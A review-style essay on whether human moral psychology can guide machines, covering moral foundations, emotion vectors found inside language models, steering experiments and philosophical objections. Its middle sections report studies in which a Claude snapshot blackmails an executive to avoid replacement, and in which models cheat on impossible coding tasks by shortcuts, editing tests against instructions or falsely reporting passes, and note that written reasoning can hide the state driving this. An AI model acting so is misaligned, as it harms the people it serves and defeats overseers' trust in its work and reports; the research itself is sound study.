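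Railton also used trolley cases to argue that intuitions are more flexible than an inborn alarm would be. Greene had attributed people's reluctance to push the man off the footbridge to an automatic response to physical force. In one of Railton's cases, you could beckon to a man across the track, who would step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. In another, you could wave five workers out of danger, but a sixth would see you and step into the trolley's path. The gestures are nearly the same and neither involves force, yet 58 per cent of his students said they should not beckon and 87 per cent said they should wave. In a third case, 70 per cent favoured pushing a man onto a suicide bomber to save a busload of people.

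He suggests that the students were judging what sort of person could do each thing. Of the students, 79 per cent would trust a friend less for beckoning, but only 13 per cent for waving. These percentages are rough, since they come from informal polls of about 40 students who saw one another's results. They are evidence against a fixed response to force, but much weaker evidence against moral foundations, which culture and experience are supposed to revise.

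The two views overlap. Railton accepts that learning needs some unlearned starting points, such as an infant's default trust in adults, and Graham and colleagues accept that most of mature morality is learned. They differ over whether any of the starting points are specifically moral. Some psychologists had attributed prejudice against gay people to evolved disgust, and Railton cites the prejudice's rapid decline as a sign that it was learned. A nativist can reply that culture modified an innate tendency, so the evidence can fit both views.

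Language models support one of Railton's claims, that a general learner can pick up distinctions between kinds of moral concern without starting with them. But these models learn from text written by people. If those people have innate moral foundations, their writing will reflect them, and a model will learn the pattern second-hand. Similarly, a model can learn from text that people fear snakes, but this isn't evidence for or against the fear being inborn.

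The models also learn differently from the infants Railton describes, who rely on their own feelings and on imagining other people's. He also describes patients with a form of dementia who keep their beliefs about right and wrong but lose much of their moral sensitivity. A direction for care inside a model might be closer to those patients' beliefs than to a healthy child's concern, and the classifiers cannot distinguish the two.

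Children and models also differ in how much language they have experienced, which may offer a way to test the innateness claim. By its 5,000th step, Reblitz-Richardson's model had processed billions of pieces of text, far more than a four-year-old has heard. Researchers could train models on roughly what a child hears and compare how quickly each learns rules about harm and arbitrary rules such as table manners. If children learned both faster, they might simply be better learners, but if they were ahead only on harm, that would be evidence that they start with something the model lacks, though it could still be Railton's empathy instead of a moral first draft.

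## Emotion representations in language models and their effect on conduct and judgement

A team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for representations of emotions inside a language model, much as other researchers looked for moral foundations, but on a much larger scale. They then tested whether the resulting emotion vectors change what the model does.

### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers fed these 205,200 stories back into the model and recorded its activity, leaving out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet. The vector for an emotion is a difference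 between two averages:

vector for desperation = average activity on desperation stories − average activity on the stories for all the emotions

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, such as being short fiction about someone's feelings. The researchers also removed the main patterns that appeared when the model processed emotionally neutral conversations.

A vector made this way might respond only to emotional words, so Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages and varied only a number in each. In one, a user has taken the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In another, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, but only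 in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the user's mood alone does not explain the difference.

The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which may be the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no pattern of activity that represents Claude's own mood throughout a conversation, although the model can access the emotions it represented earlier.

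They also compared the vectors with human ratings of emotion words. The two main dimensions along which the vectors differ correspond roughly to pleasantness and arousal, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.66. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on a Gemma model that had never been trained as an assistant and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67, but the arousal dimension was less stable and disappeared with a shorter list of emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two small assistant models and found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 for pleasantness. For arousal, the correlation was at most 0.45, and at most 0.21 when a different model had written the stories.

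Hollowell's result is good evidence that models acquire this structure by learning to predict text, but weaker evidence that the structure affects what they do. Much of the pleasantness dimension was already present in the numbers Gemma assigns to each word before it processes any context, so a model could arrange emotions sensibly without using that arrangement to decide anything.

### What the model would rather do

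Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors affect choices. They wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which it preferred in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

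The researchers then measured the activation of each emotion vector while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, they steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation.

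This is much better evidence than the correlations alone. But the preferences are still only the model's answers when asked to choose between two options, and the push was large, about half the size of the model's typical activity at those layers.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes two tests of conduct. In the first, Claude plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, and again as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Its activation returned to normal when the model went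 back to ordinary email.

Without steering, the model chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports rates of 72 per cent when the researchers steered towards desperation and away from calm, and 0 per cent when they steered the opposite way. These rates come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

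Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Making the model less "nervous" also increased blackmail, which fits William James's view that fear can hold an impulse back.

The second test used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" made such cheating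 more common, while steering with "calm" reduced it.

Reducing the "calm" vector and increasing the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often by the same amount. With less "calm", its text included outbursts in capital letters, but with more "desperate", its written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning could therefore miss the state that was affecting its behaviour. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning.

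### Desperation, or a task that is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later tested whether desperation is the right name for what makes a model cheat. They had three open models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or repairing a leak, that were going well or badly. The stories could not use emotional words or state how the task was going. The difference between the models' average activations on the two kinds of story gave a direction that they called task badness. This direction became more active as they told a model that its fix had failed more times, up to about ten, but not when they increased the number of seconds the test had taken, which was in the same message.

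The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task whose tests contradict each other. The honest response is to report the contradiction, and the instructions forbid changing the tests. The model changed them anyway in 97 per cent of attempts. The table shows how often it changed the tests when the researchers subtracted various directions at equal strength.

| Direction subtracted | Attempts with cheating |
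|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | About the same |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Emotional part of task badness | 33% |

The table supports Anthropic's finding about desperation in a different model, but it also shows why such experiments need controls. Subtracting nostalgia, which has nothing to do with failing tests, produced about two-fifths of the reduction that subtracting desperation did. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) also showed the need for controls in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a study of two small Qwen models. Removing the emotion directions reduced the models' accuracy at classifying tweets as positive or negative by only one or two percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size. On film reviews, the extra loss was not statistically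 significant.

The last row of the table covers the part of task badness that overlaps with emotion vectors, mainly those for desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. This blend had a stronger effect than desperation alone, so a single emotion word may be too narrow to describe the state.

With moderate steering, Qwen still recognised that it could not satisfy the tests, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Doubling the strength ended the cheating altogether, but for a bad reason: in 13 of 20 attempts, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. Judged by the cheating rate alone, this setting would have looked the best.

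Without steering, task badness also rose over the ten turns before Qwen cheated and fell sharply afterwards. But most of the runs without cheating reached the same level at some point, so no particular level makes a model cheat. The natural rise was only about a tenth the size of the change applied in the steering experiments, and it probably explains only part of the cheating without steering. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction was as active in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, although subtracting it still reduced cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed how often the model tampered with tests, but it made no difference in a business task where the instructions left it unclear whether opening a competitor's file was forbidden.

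### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they say these states may work quite differently from human emotions. In their account, the assistant resembles a character in a story that the model is writing. To write what a desperate character would do next, the model draws on what it has learned about desperate people. When the character is an assistant with access to email, what the model writes is carried out as an action. Anthropic also used emotion probes in its welfare assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

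The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the term "functional emotions" claims too much. They would not require a body or conscious feeling, but they argue that an emotion must interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how the mind works in response. On the first requirement, they object that a consistent vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than an instance of it, because studies of human brains have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion.

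This objection is weaker than it looks because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can exist even if the individual cases vary a great deal. The vectors therefore do not show that every fearful passage produces the same activity in Claude. Lisa Feldman Barrett makes the same point about the patterns that computers find in human brain scans.

Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is that human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas Claude's vectors only change what it is likely to write next, as any other part of the context would. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood, which supports this objection. The later Qwen results count somewhat against it. The state built up over several turns and subsided when the problem went away. Steering changed how long the model persisted and, at high strength, whether it registered failure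 at all. These are changes in how the model deals with a task, though nobody has shown that they amount to the coordinated reorganisation that Goldenberg and Gross have in mind.

The steering results matter more than the dispute for predicting whether a model will cheat. The dispute is more relevant to whether the model has anything like the druggist's anger or Heinz's fear, which none of these experiments can settle.

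### A narrator's feelings and a model's verdict

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, studied how models judge other people's conduct when the person describing it mentions an emotion. They took 4,678 contested situations from Social-Chem-101, the dataset of everyday norms. All of them originally came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion for each situation from a list of twelve, and used one of four templates to write a version with each emotion. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" in one version and began with "Feeling sadness" in the other.

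Seven models rated each version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The first two columns of figures in the table show the average change from the original version.

| Judge | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
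| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

Positive emotions generally raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and negative emotions lowered them, but three of the seven models did not fit this pattern in one column. Ratings changed most in the smallest models and, on average, hardly changed in the two strongest.

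The last column comes from a second dataset, in which people claim to deserve something. The claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words, two of them reasonable and two not. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. When Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims, the model's ratings of the reasonable and unreasonable pairs swapped in up to 20 per cent of groups.

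That figure probably overstates the harm, because the formula counts any change in the order, including cases in which the emotion corrected a model that had been wrong. Saim and Jiang also did not test a neutral phrase, such as "On a Tuesday", which might have disrupted the small models' ratings too.

The comparison with people is suggestive at best. Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations, and on average they found the acts slightly more acceptable with either kind of emotion. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' bias and call the difference an alignment gap. But the four raters disagreed with one another. With a negative emotion, one lowered the ratings by 0.26 on average and another raised them by 0.85. GPT-5.1's average shifts were no larger than the people's, so any difference in size is mainly between people and the weaker models.

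The instructions may also have enlarged the effect. A model saw all three versions together and was told to compare the emotional ones with the original and consider how much the emotion changed the act's acceptability. It could reasonably infer that the emotion should make some difference.

### When the feeling is evidence

Saim and Jiang treat the shifts as a weakness because the act stays the same when the emotion changes. But changing the emotion can change what a reader learns about the act. One of their templates begins "Out of compassion", which gives a motive, and motives affect moral verdicts, as in the Heinz case. Compassion produced the largest increases in acceptability of any positive emotion, and at least some of those increases seem reasonable.

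Remorse is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Although it is unpleasant, most models rated acts as more acceptable when the narrator felt it, as did all four people. In the OCC model, people feel remorse only if they disapprove of what they did, so a reader can infer that the narrator accepts the standard and is less likely to do the same again. Relief tended to lower the ratings, and Saim and Jiang suggest that it implies the narrator expected trouble. Both explanations treat the emotion as information about the narrator, which is hard to reconcile with calling every shift in the ratings a bias.

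Still, what an emotion reveals about a person may have little bearing on how good or bad the act is. Someone who feels remorse about buying a puppy from a breeder may be more considerate than someone who feels joy, but the purchase does the same good or harm. A model should therefore mostly ignore the difference when rating the act, though it can consider it when judging the buyer. Emotion matters even less for the claims about deserving something, because feeling sad does not entitle anyone to a birthday dinner. A model that always gave a better rating when a narrator mentioned remorse would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone can claim to feel it.

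A fairer test would separate relevant feelings from irrelevant ones. The narrator might be sad about what they did in one version and about a football result in another, and a good judge would respond only to the first, if to either. Laboratory studies suggest that irrelevant disgust has almost no effect on people's verdicts, but those studies changed the feelings of the person judging, whereas Saim and Jiang changed only the feelings of the person being judged. Researchers could test whether a model's own emotion representations affect its moral verdicts by steering its emotion vectors while it rates an unaltered story.

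### Paying to punish

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked models to report their own emotions during a game. One player split 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing. Before deciding, the observer rated how pleasant and intense their feelings were. The researchers compared 1,017 people with four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, each of which played as 1,017 characters based on those people.

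The models punished more often than people did, and the cost of punishing affected them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The models rarely punished an equal split, but punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair. Both people and models punished more when their feelings were less pleasant, but the correlation was much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19). These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

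In a second experiment, some players made the same decisions without reporting their emotions. Being asked to report emotions made both people and all four models punish more. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models, and argue that it rules out the explanation that the models merely inherited the pattern from training data.

The experiment shows that asking a model to report its feelings affects its decision, but not that an emotion-like state produces the effect. Once a model has written that it feels very bad, those words are part of the text it continues, and it could have learned from human writing in its training data that angry people often go on to punish. Liu and colleagues also tested whether any extra question would have the same effect, by having some players solve sums instead of reporting feelings. They found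 that the sums did not increase punishment, but they report this result only for people.

The costs are hard to compare too. Each point was worth a hundredth of a yuan to the people, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan. The points were worth nothing to the models, so it may be sensible for a model's choices not to depend on the cost. Steering would again be a better test, because if adding "angry" increased punishment when the model had written nothing about its feelings, a written report could not explain the effect.

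### Learned and programmed emotion

In the OCC example of the colleague who takes the credit, a programmer supplies the numbers and formula that produce the anger. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on 12 messages to Claude, including a similar one from a user whose coworker had won a promotion with the user's work. The vectors generally matched the emotions that the messages were meant to evoke, though nobody had written a rule about credit. The model had learned the connection from text, and what it had learned also covers situations that no programmer would have thought to list.

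Learned emotion representations are harder to inspect than programmed ones. The designer of an OCC program can look up the standard that led to its anger, but an emotion vector shows only which emotion is represented and how strongly, not whose it is or what caused it. The "desperate" vector can represent an executive's desperation in one email and Alex's in the next, whereas a programmed emotion belongs to one agent.

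The two also differ in how they affect conduct. The Turin agent's choices do not depend on its emotions, and nobody reported switching off LIDA's feelings to see what would change. Steering a language model's emotion representations is close to that experiment, and it changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail. Minsky's idea that an emotional state switches a mind to a different way of working fits these results better than it fitted EM-ONE, whose robots had no emotions.

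A programmer can make a simulated creature less fearful by lowering one number, and will know which calculations that changes, but suppressing desperation in a language model may also suppress its ability to notice that it has failed. Anthropic warns that a model trained not to express emotion might keep its emotion representations and learn to hide them. The company would rather influence the representations earlier, by choosing training text in which people stay composed under pressure. Its assistant training had already made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

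## Whether human psychology can tell a machine what is right

Predicting every human moral verdict correctly might not be enough for a machine to determine what is right, because facts about how people judge do not settle how anyone ought to judge. Some philosophers also think that moral judgement requires feeling, and an accurate copy of human judgement would reproduce its errors. These objections apply to models based on drives, moral stages, appraisals and moral foundations.

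### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true, because an argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise. Psychological descriptions of how people judge contain no moral premises, so they cannot establish on their own what a machine ought to do.

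In the trolley experiments, more people approved of dropping a man through a trapdoor than of pushing him. A designer can conclude that physical force affects people's verdicts, but not that it should affect a robot's. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, notes that an automatic reaction to force would explain why people treat the two cases differently but would do little to justify it. Some philosophers infer that we should disregard the reluctance to push, but that inference also depends on the moral premise that using one's muscles makes no moral difference.

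More data on what people judge to be right would not settle what is right. Over several years, Railton asked his students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall and kill its occupant to spare five people on a crossing. Approval rose from 35 to 65 per cent. He suggests that students at first thought of the car as a person making a choice, and later thought about which general rule would be best. That may well explain the change, but a designer still has to decide whether the later students judged better. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that the same choice can express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the record of it is identical in each case.

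The simplest remedy is to add the missing premise. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers one candidate, that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reject a similar premise because people often behave in ways that no machine should imitate. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. Kohlberg had a better candidate, arguing that the later moral stages are better because they resolve conflicts that the earlier ones leave open, not merely because people reach them later. But that is a standard for good moral reasoning, and he could not have derived it from his interviews with boys in Chicago.

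### Predicting judgements and weighing them

The best replies claim only that psychology can help a machine predict people's judgements, which it may need to do before it can respect them. To avoid humiliating a patient, for example, a care robot has to know what she would find humiliating. Kim and colleagues accept this much. In their scheme, an action must meet conditions set by principles such as respect for autonomy, and observing what people value and believe helps to establish whether it does. Delphi's developers defended it on similar grounds, as a model of people's judgements that other systems could use.

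This reply assumes that people's judgements ought to count in decisions that affect them. Few would deny this, but it doesn't settle how much those judgements should count or whose should prevail. A perfect model of people's judgements could predict that the druggist objects to the theft and that Heinz's wife does not, but it would still have no way to choose between them.

A more ambitious reply treats intuitions as evidence. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people start from their considered judgements about cases, look for principles that fit them, and revise whichever is less credible when the two conflict. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this with the training of language models. In this comparison, the training text corresponds to the initial intuitions, the model's resulting behaviour to the principles, and repeated rounds of criticism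 and retraining to the mutual adjustment. Testers check whether the equilibrium holds by trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison is loose because Rawls wanted to start from judgements that people make calmly and with nothing to gain, whereas the training text includes much that people wrote in anger or to sell something. Also, a person who gives up a principle has usually seen what is wrong with it, while training may only make a model less likely to repeat an answer that somebody rated poorly.

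Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson used intuitions as evidence more directly. Professional ethicists said which action was preferable in several cases, and a program inferred a general principle from their answers. The Andersons followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that the convictions of thoughtful people are evidence in ethics, as sense perceptions are in science. Kim and colleagues object that ethicists disagree, and that we cannot tell whether their intuitions are reliable without already knowing the right principles.

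The charge of circularity also applies to the principles that Kim and colleagues prefer, since people accept a principle partly because it leads to sensible verdicts. It applies to perception too, since people can't check their senses without relying on a sense. Disagreement is the more serious problem, because people agree far more about what they see than about what is right. Psychologists can help weigh the evidence by finding intuitions that change with, say, the order of the questions. Discounting those intuitions assumes that the order is morally irrelevant, which hardly anyone would dispute.

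| What the machine does | Moral premise it relies on |
|---|---|
| Copies people's judgements | Machines ought to judge as people do |
| Predicts people's judgements in order to respect them | People's judgements ought to count in decisions that affect them |
| Treats considered judgements as evidence | Considered judgements deserve some trust, and more if they fit together |
| Infers people's values from their choices and serves those values | People's choices are a guide to what is worth promoting, and one scale can measure it all |

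Spizzirri objects that the approach in the last row moves the gap between "is" and "ought" without crossing it. The same is true of every row, because facts alone cannot establish what is right. Each approach therefore needs a moral premise and should be judged on whether that premise is a good one. Spizzirri's better argument is that the last row's premise is false. He relies on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct numbers for honesty and the protection of life for the Turin agent's designer to find.

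### Whether judging requires feeling

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that morality depends on emotions, which help people notice what matters in a situation. Robots have no feelings, so he thought they could at most follow rules. He compared such a robot to a psychopath and thought it would be dangerous. But he also pointed out that people cannot inspect one another's feelings and have to rely on appearances, so a robot that learned to appear emotional and moral might be moral enough for many purposes. This plausibly explains how people come to accept each other as moral, but it offers little protection against a machine that learns only the appearance.

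Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches the stricter conclusion that algorithms cannot act for moral reasons and are not morally responsible, because they feel nothing. In her view, acting for a moral reason requires valuing something, and only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything. Without feeling, "values" are just entries in a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She imagines a creature that behaves exactly like a moral person but feels nothing. If you ask it to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts you, it may step off, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain.

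An obvious reply is that a machine is a moral agent if it does everything a moral agent does, but Véliz doubts that any machine will. She argues that algorithms follow substitutes for moral reasons, and that these substitutes fail in new situations. An algorithm with the rule never to make people cry, for example, will refuse to vaccinate a child. The example fits the rule-following programs she had in mind, but current language models have no trouble with vaccination. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, but a language model will often change its answer when a user presents a good argument. Her case now depends mostly on the premise that valuing requires feeling.

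Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the premise that moral agency requires consciousness by examining whether each ability a moral agent needs depends on it. People can act without consciousness, as drivers do when they brake without noticing. Someone who has never felt pain can still understand much about it, including that people want it to stop and that causing it is usually wrong. An agent that believes helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, acts for a moral reason when it helps.

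Véliz concedes that nobody needs to experience every kind of pain to sympathise with it. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has felt other kinds of pain. Semler replies that this limited experience explains less than it seems to, because ordinary sadness does not teach anyone what depression is like, and people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they cannot imagine being one.

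The octopus example is not decisive, because the people who care about octopuses have all felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and that her claim is speculative in that respect. She and Véliz also disagree about what it means to want something. Semler identifies a desire by what it makes an agent do, so on her view a machine can have one. Véliz holds that an agent wants a goal only if it feels a pull towards it. No experiment on behaviour could settle this, because both could accept the same results.

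In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) ask what consciousness contributes to a moral decision. Based on LIDA, they answer that it makes information available to the whole system and keeps attention on a problem that no habit fits. Wallach suspects that this ability and moral decision-making evolved together. An animal that sees a distant predator may have no automatic response, but if it keeps watching, it may notice that the predator has eaten its fill and go back to feeding its young.

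A program can perform both functions, at least in principle. Wallach and colleagues count any choice as moral if concern for its effects on others influences it, and they do not think all such choices require empathy. A machine could presumably divide an inheritance fairly without empathy, but it might need it to comfort the heirs. If only living organisms can feel, a machine could work out what the heirs feel but never share it. Wallach and colleagues leave open how much that would matter.

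### Railton's plan for ethical learning

Railton gives the most developed account of how a machine might become sensitive to moral considerations without feeling anything. It would be sensitive, in his sense, if it could reliably detect what matters morally in a situation and respond appropriately. He compares this to translating François Villon's line about *les neiges d'antan*. A good translator writes "the snows of yesteryear" rather than "the snows of previous years", and a machine might make the same choice without feeling nostalgic. Similarly, a machine could infer people's goals and feelings from their behaviour and give those goals and feelings weight for their own sake.

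Railton would not program moral principles into a machine or align it with the preferences of the people around it, because children don't learn morality either way. Three- and four-year-olds resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. He would start the machine with curiosity and a willingness to trust and cooperate, which it could revise with experience. It would then learn by predicting what people do next, at first an instant ahead and later minutes ahead, and by working with them on shared tasks. It could also question its own goals, and he considers such a machine less dangerous than a capable one that cannot.

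The success of language models supports part of this plan. By predicting text, they have learned to recognise harm, broken promises and unfair shares without a list of definitions. But prediction does not make a machine give weight to people's goals. A con artist predicts people well, and some language models, when playing the person under pressure, chose an act they had judged to be wrong. In Railton's plan, concern for others has to come from the initial willingness to cooperate, and he leaves engineers to work out how to build that.

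He does offer a reason to hope that intelligence and moral sensitivity go together. Psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, and communities whose members cooperate learn more than communities of cheats. He adds that superintelligent machines should see that people are worth more to them as partners than as servants. That last argument holds only while people have something to contribute, so it offers little reassurance about machines that do everything better than people.

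### Judging well, answering for it and being wronged

Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients receive a scarce drug. The program judges well if it gives the drug to the patients with the strongest claims and ignores irrelevant details. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the program feels anything. If machines without feeling turned out to judge badly, that would support Coeckelbergh's original fear, but nobody can justify that fear by defining judgement as something only feeling beings do.

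Véliz is more persuasive on whether the program is responsible for its decisions. Locking a robot in a cell punishes it only if it values its freedom. She also warns that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to hold the hospital and the developer to account, but weaker evidence that a machine could never be responsible, because an employer can be accountable for an employee who is also at fault. Semler thinks that a machine could deserve praise or blame without being able to enjoy or suffer from it.

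A further question is whether the program is a moral subject, a being that people can wrong. A newborn baby is one, although it makes no moral judgements. Semler allows for the reverse, a machine that acts for moral reasons but is owed nothing because it has no experiences. The functional emotions that Anthropic found in Claude affect how it behaves, but they do not show that anyone can wrong it. Thagard's reply to Hinton, that computers can only simulate caring, also concerns what a machine is more than how well it would look after people.

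### Copying the faults

People favour their relatives and their own group, and they accept excuses from themselves that they would reject from anyone else. A faithful copy of human moral psychology would include these tendencies. Railton reports that infants come to prefer familiar people, and later members of their own group, as they learn more about social relations, though researchers dispute whether the preference is inborn. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

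Whether partiality is wrong depends on a person's role. Few people would blame Heinz for doing more for his wife than for a stranger, and many would think less of him if he did not. But a judge who favoured his wife in court would be corrupt. A machine that serves thousands of people is usually more like the judge than the husband, so a tendency that is harmless or even admirable in a person may be wrong in a machine that copies it.

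One could reply that designers can copy selectively, keeping care and fairness and leaving out tribal loyalty. They already do something like this. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest it might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York pavement, so its good behaviour depended on the pedestrians it learned from. In their view, someone who shields a machine from bad examples bases its norms on the trainers' principles rather than on observed human values. They consider this reasonable, provided the trainers state and justify their principles.

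The Moral Machine shows how easily researchers can choose what to include without explaining the choice. Its website collected more than 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare, and researchers used such answers to estimate how much people value young and old, or male and female, victims. The scenarios did not mention race. Kim and colleagues point out that this omission is an ethical choice, and that the result is neither an accurate picture of a culture nor a set of values that anyone has justified. Most people would agree with leaving race out, but whoever does so needs a reason and has to explain why it does not also apply to age or sex.

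One possible standard is to keep the tendencies that people still endorse when they imagine being on the losing side, since they readily condemn favouritism and self-serving excuses in others. This is close to Kohlberg's stage 6, and it assumes the moral premise that impartial reflection should overrule a first reaction. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practice in which each will work. That practice might supply a more specific standard, since experienced nurses, for example, can tell good nursing from bad. It would be less useful where the whole profession shares a fault.

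Spizzirri would add that no fixed selection lasts. An assistant might learn to obtain users' consent before it acts, then grow so close to them that they agree to things they would once have refused. The original rule does not distinguish free consent from consent that the assistant has cultivated. He therefore wants values that stay open to revision. His example is good, but openness alone is not a safeguard, since any Twitter user could change Tay's behaviour. Someone still needs a standard for distinguishing improvements from corruptions.

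Selection may also be technically difficult. In the language models that Yu and colleagues studied, the directions for loyalty and authority were nearly the same, so a designer who tried to weaken tribal loyalty might also weaken respect for legitimate rules.

### Where the objections apply

All three objections matter most when a theory is a component of the machine, because it then affects what the machine does. A designer who builds in drives or moral foundations has to justify each one and its strength, and any human faults among them will show up in the machine's conduct. Whether the component needs real feeling is partly an empirical question. If a number can have the same effect on decisions as an emotion, the lack of feeling matters only for the machine's responsibility and moral status.

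Labels that record what readers think of a character or an act are safer, because people can use them as descriptions. A dataset of such labels should even include prejudices if the aim is to predict what prejudiced people will say. The argument from feeling hardly matters for prediction, since nobody needs to feel anger to predict that a druggist will be angry. The labels become a problem when a system presents the majority's label to a user as the right answer.

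The gap between "is" and "ought" is the main threat to tests of machine moral judgement. A researcher who treats a stage 5 answer as better than a stage 4 answer relies on Kohlberg's moral standard as well as his psychology. If a machine passes by resembling people, it can also pass by making human mistakes. Véliz's zombie would score exactly as well as a person, so no score could refute her argument.

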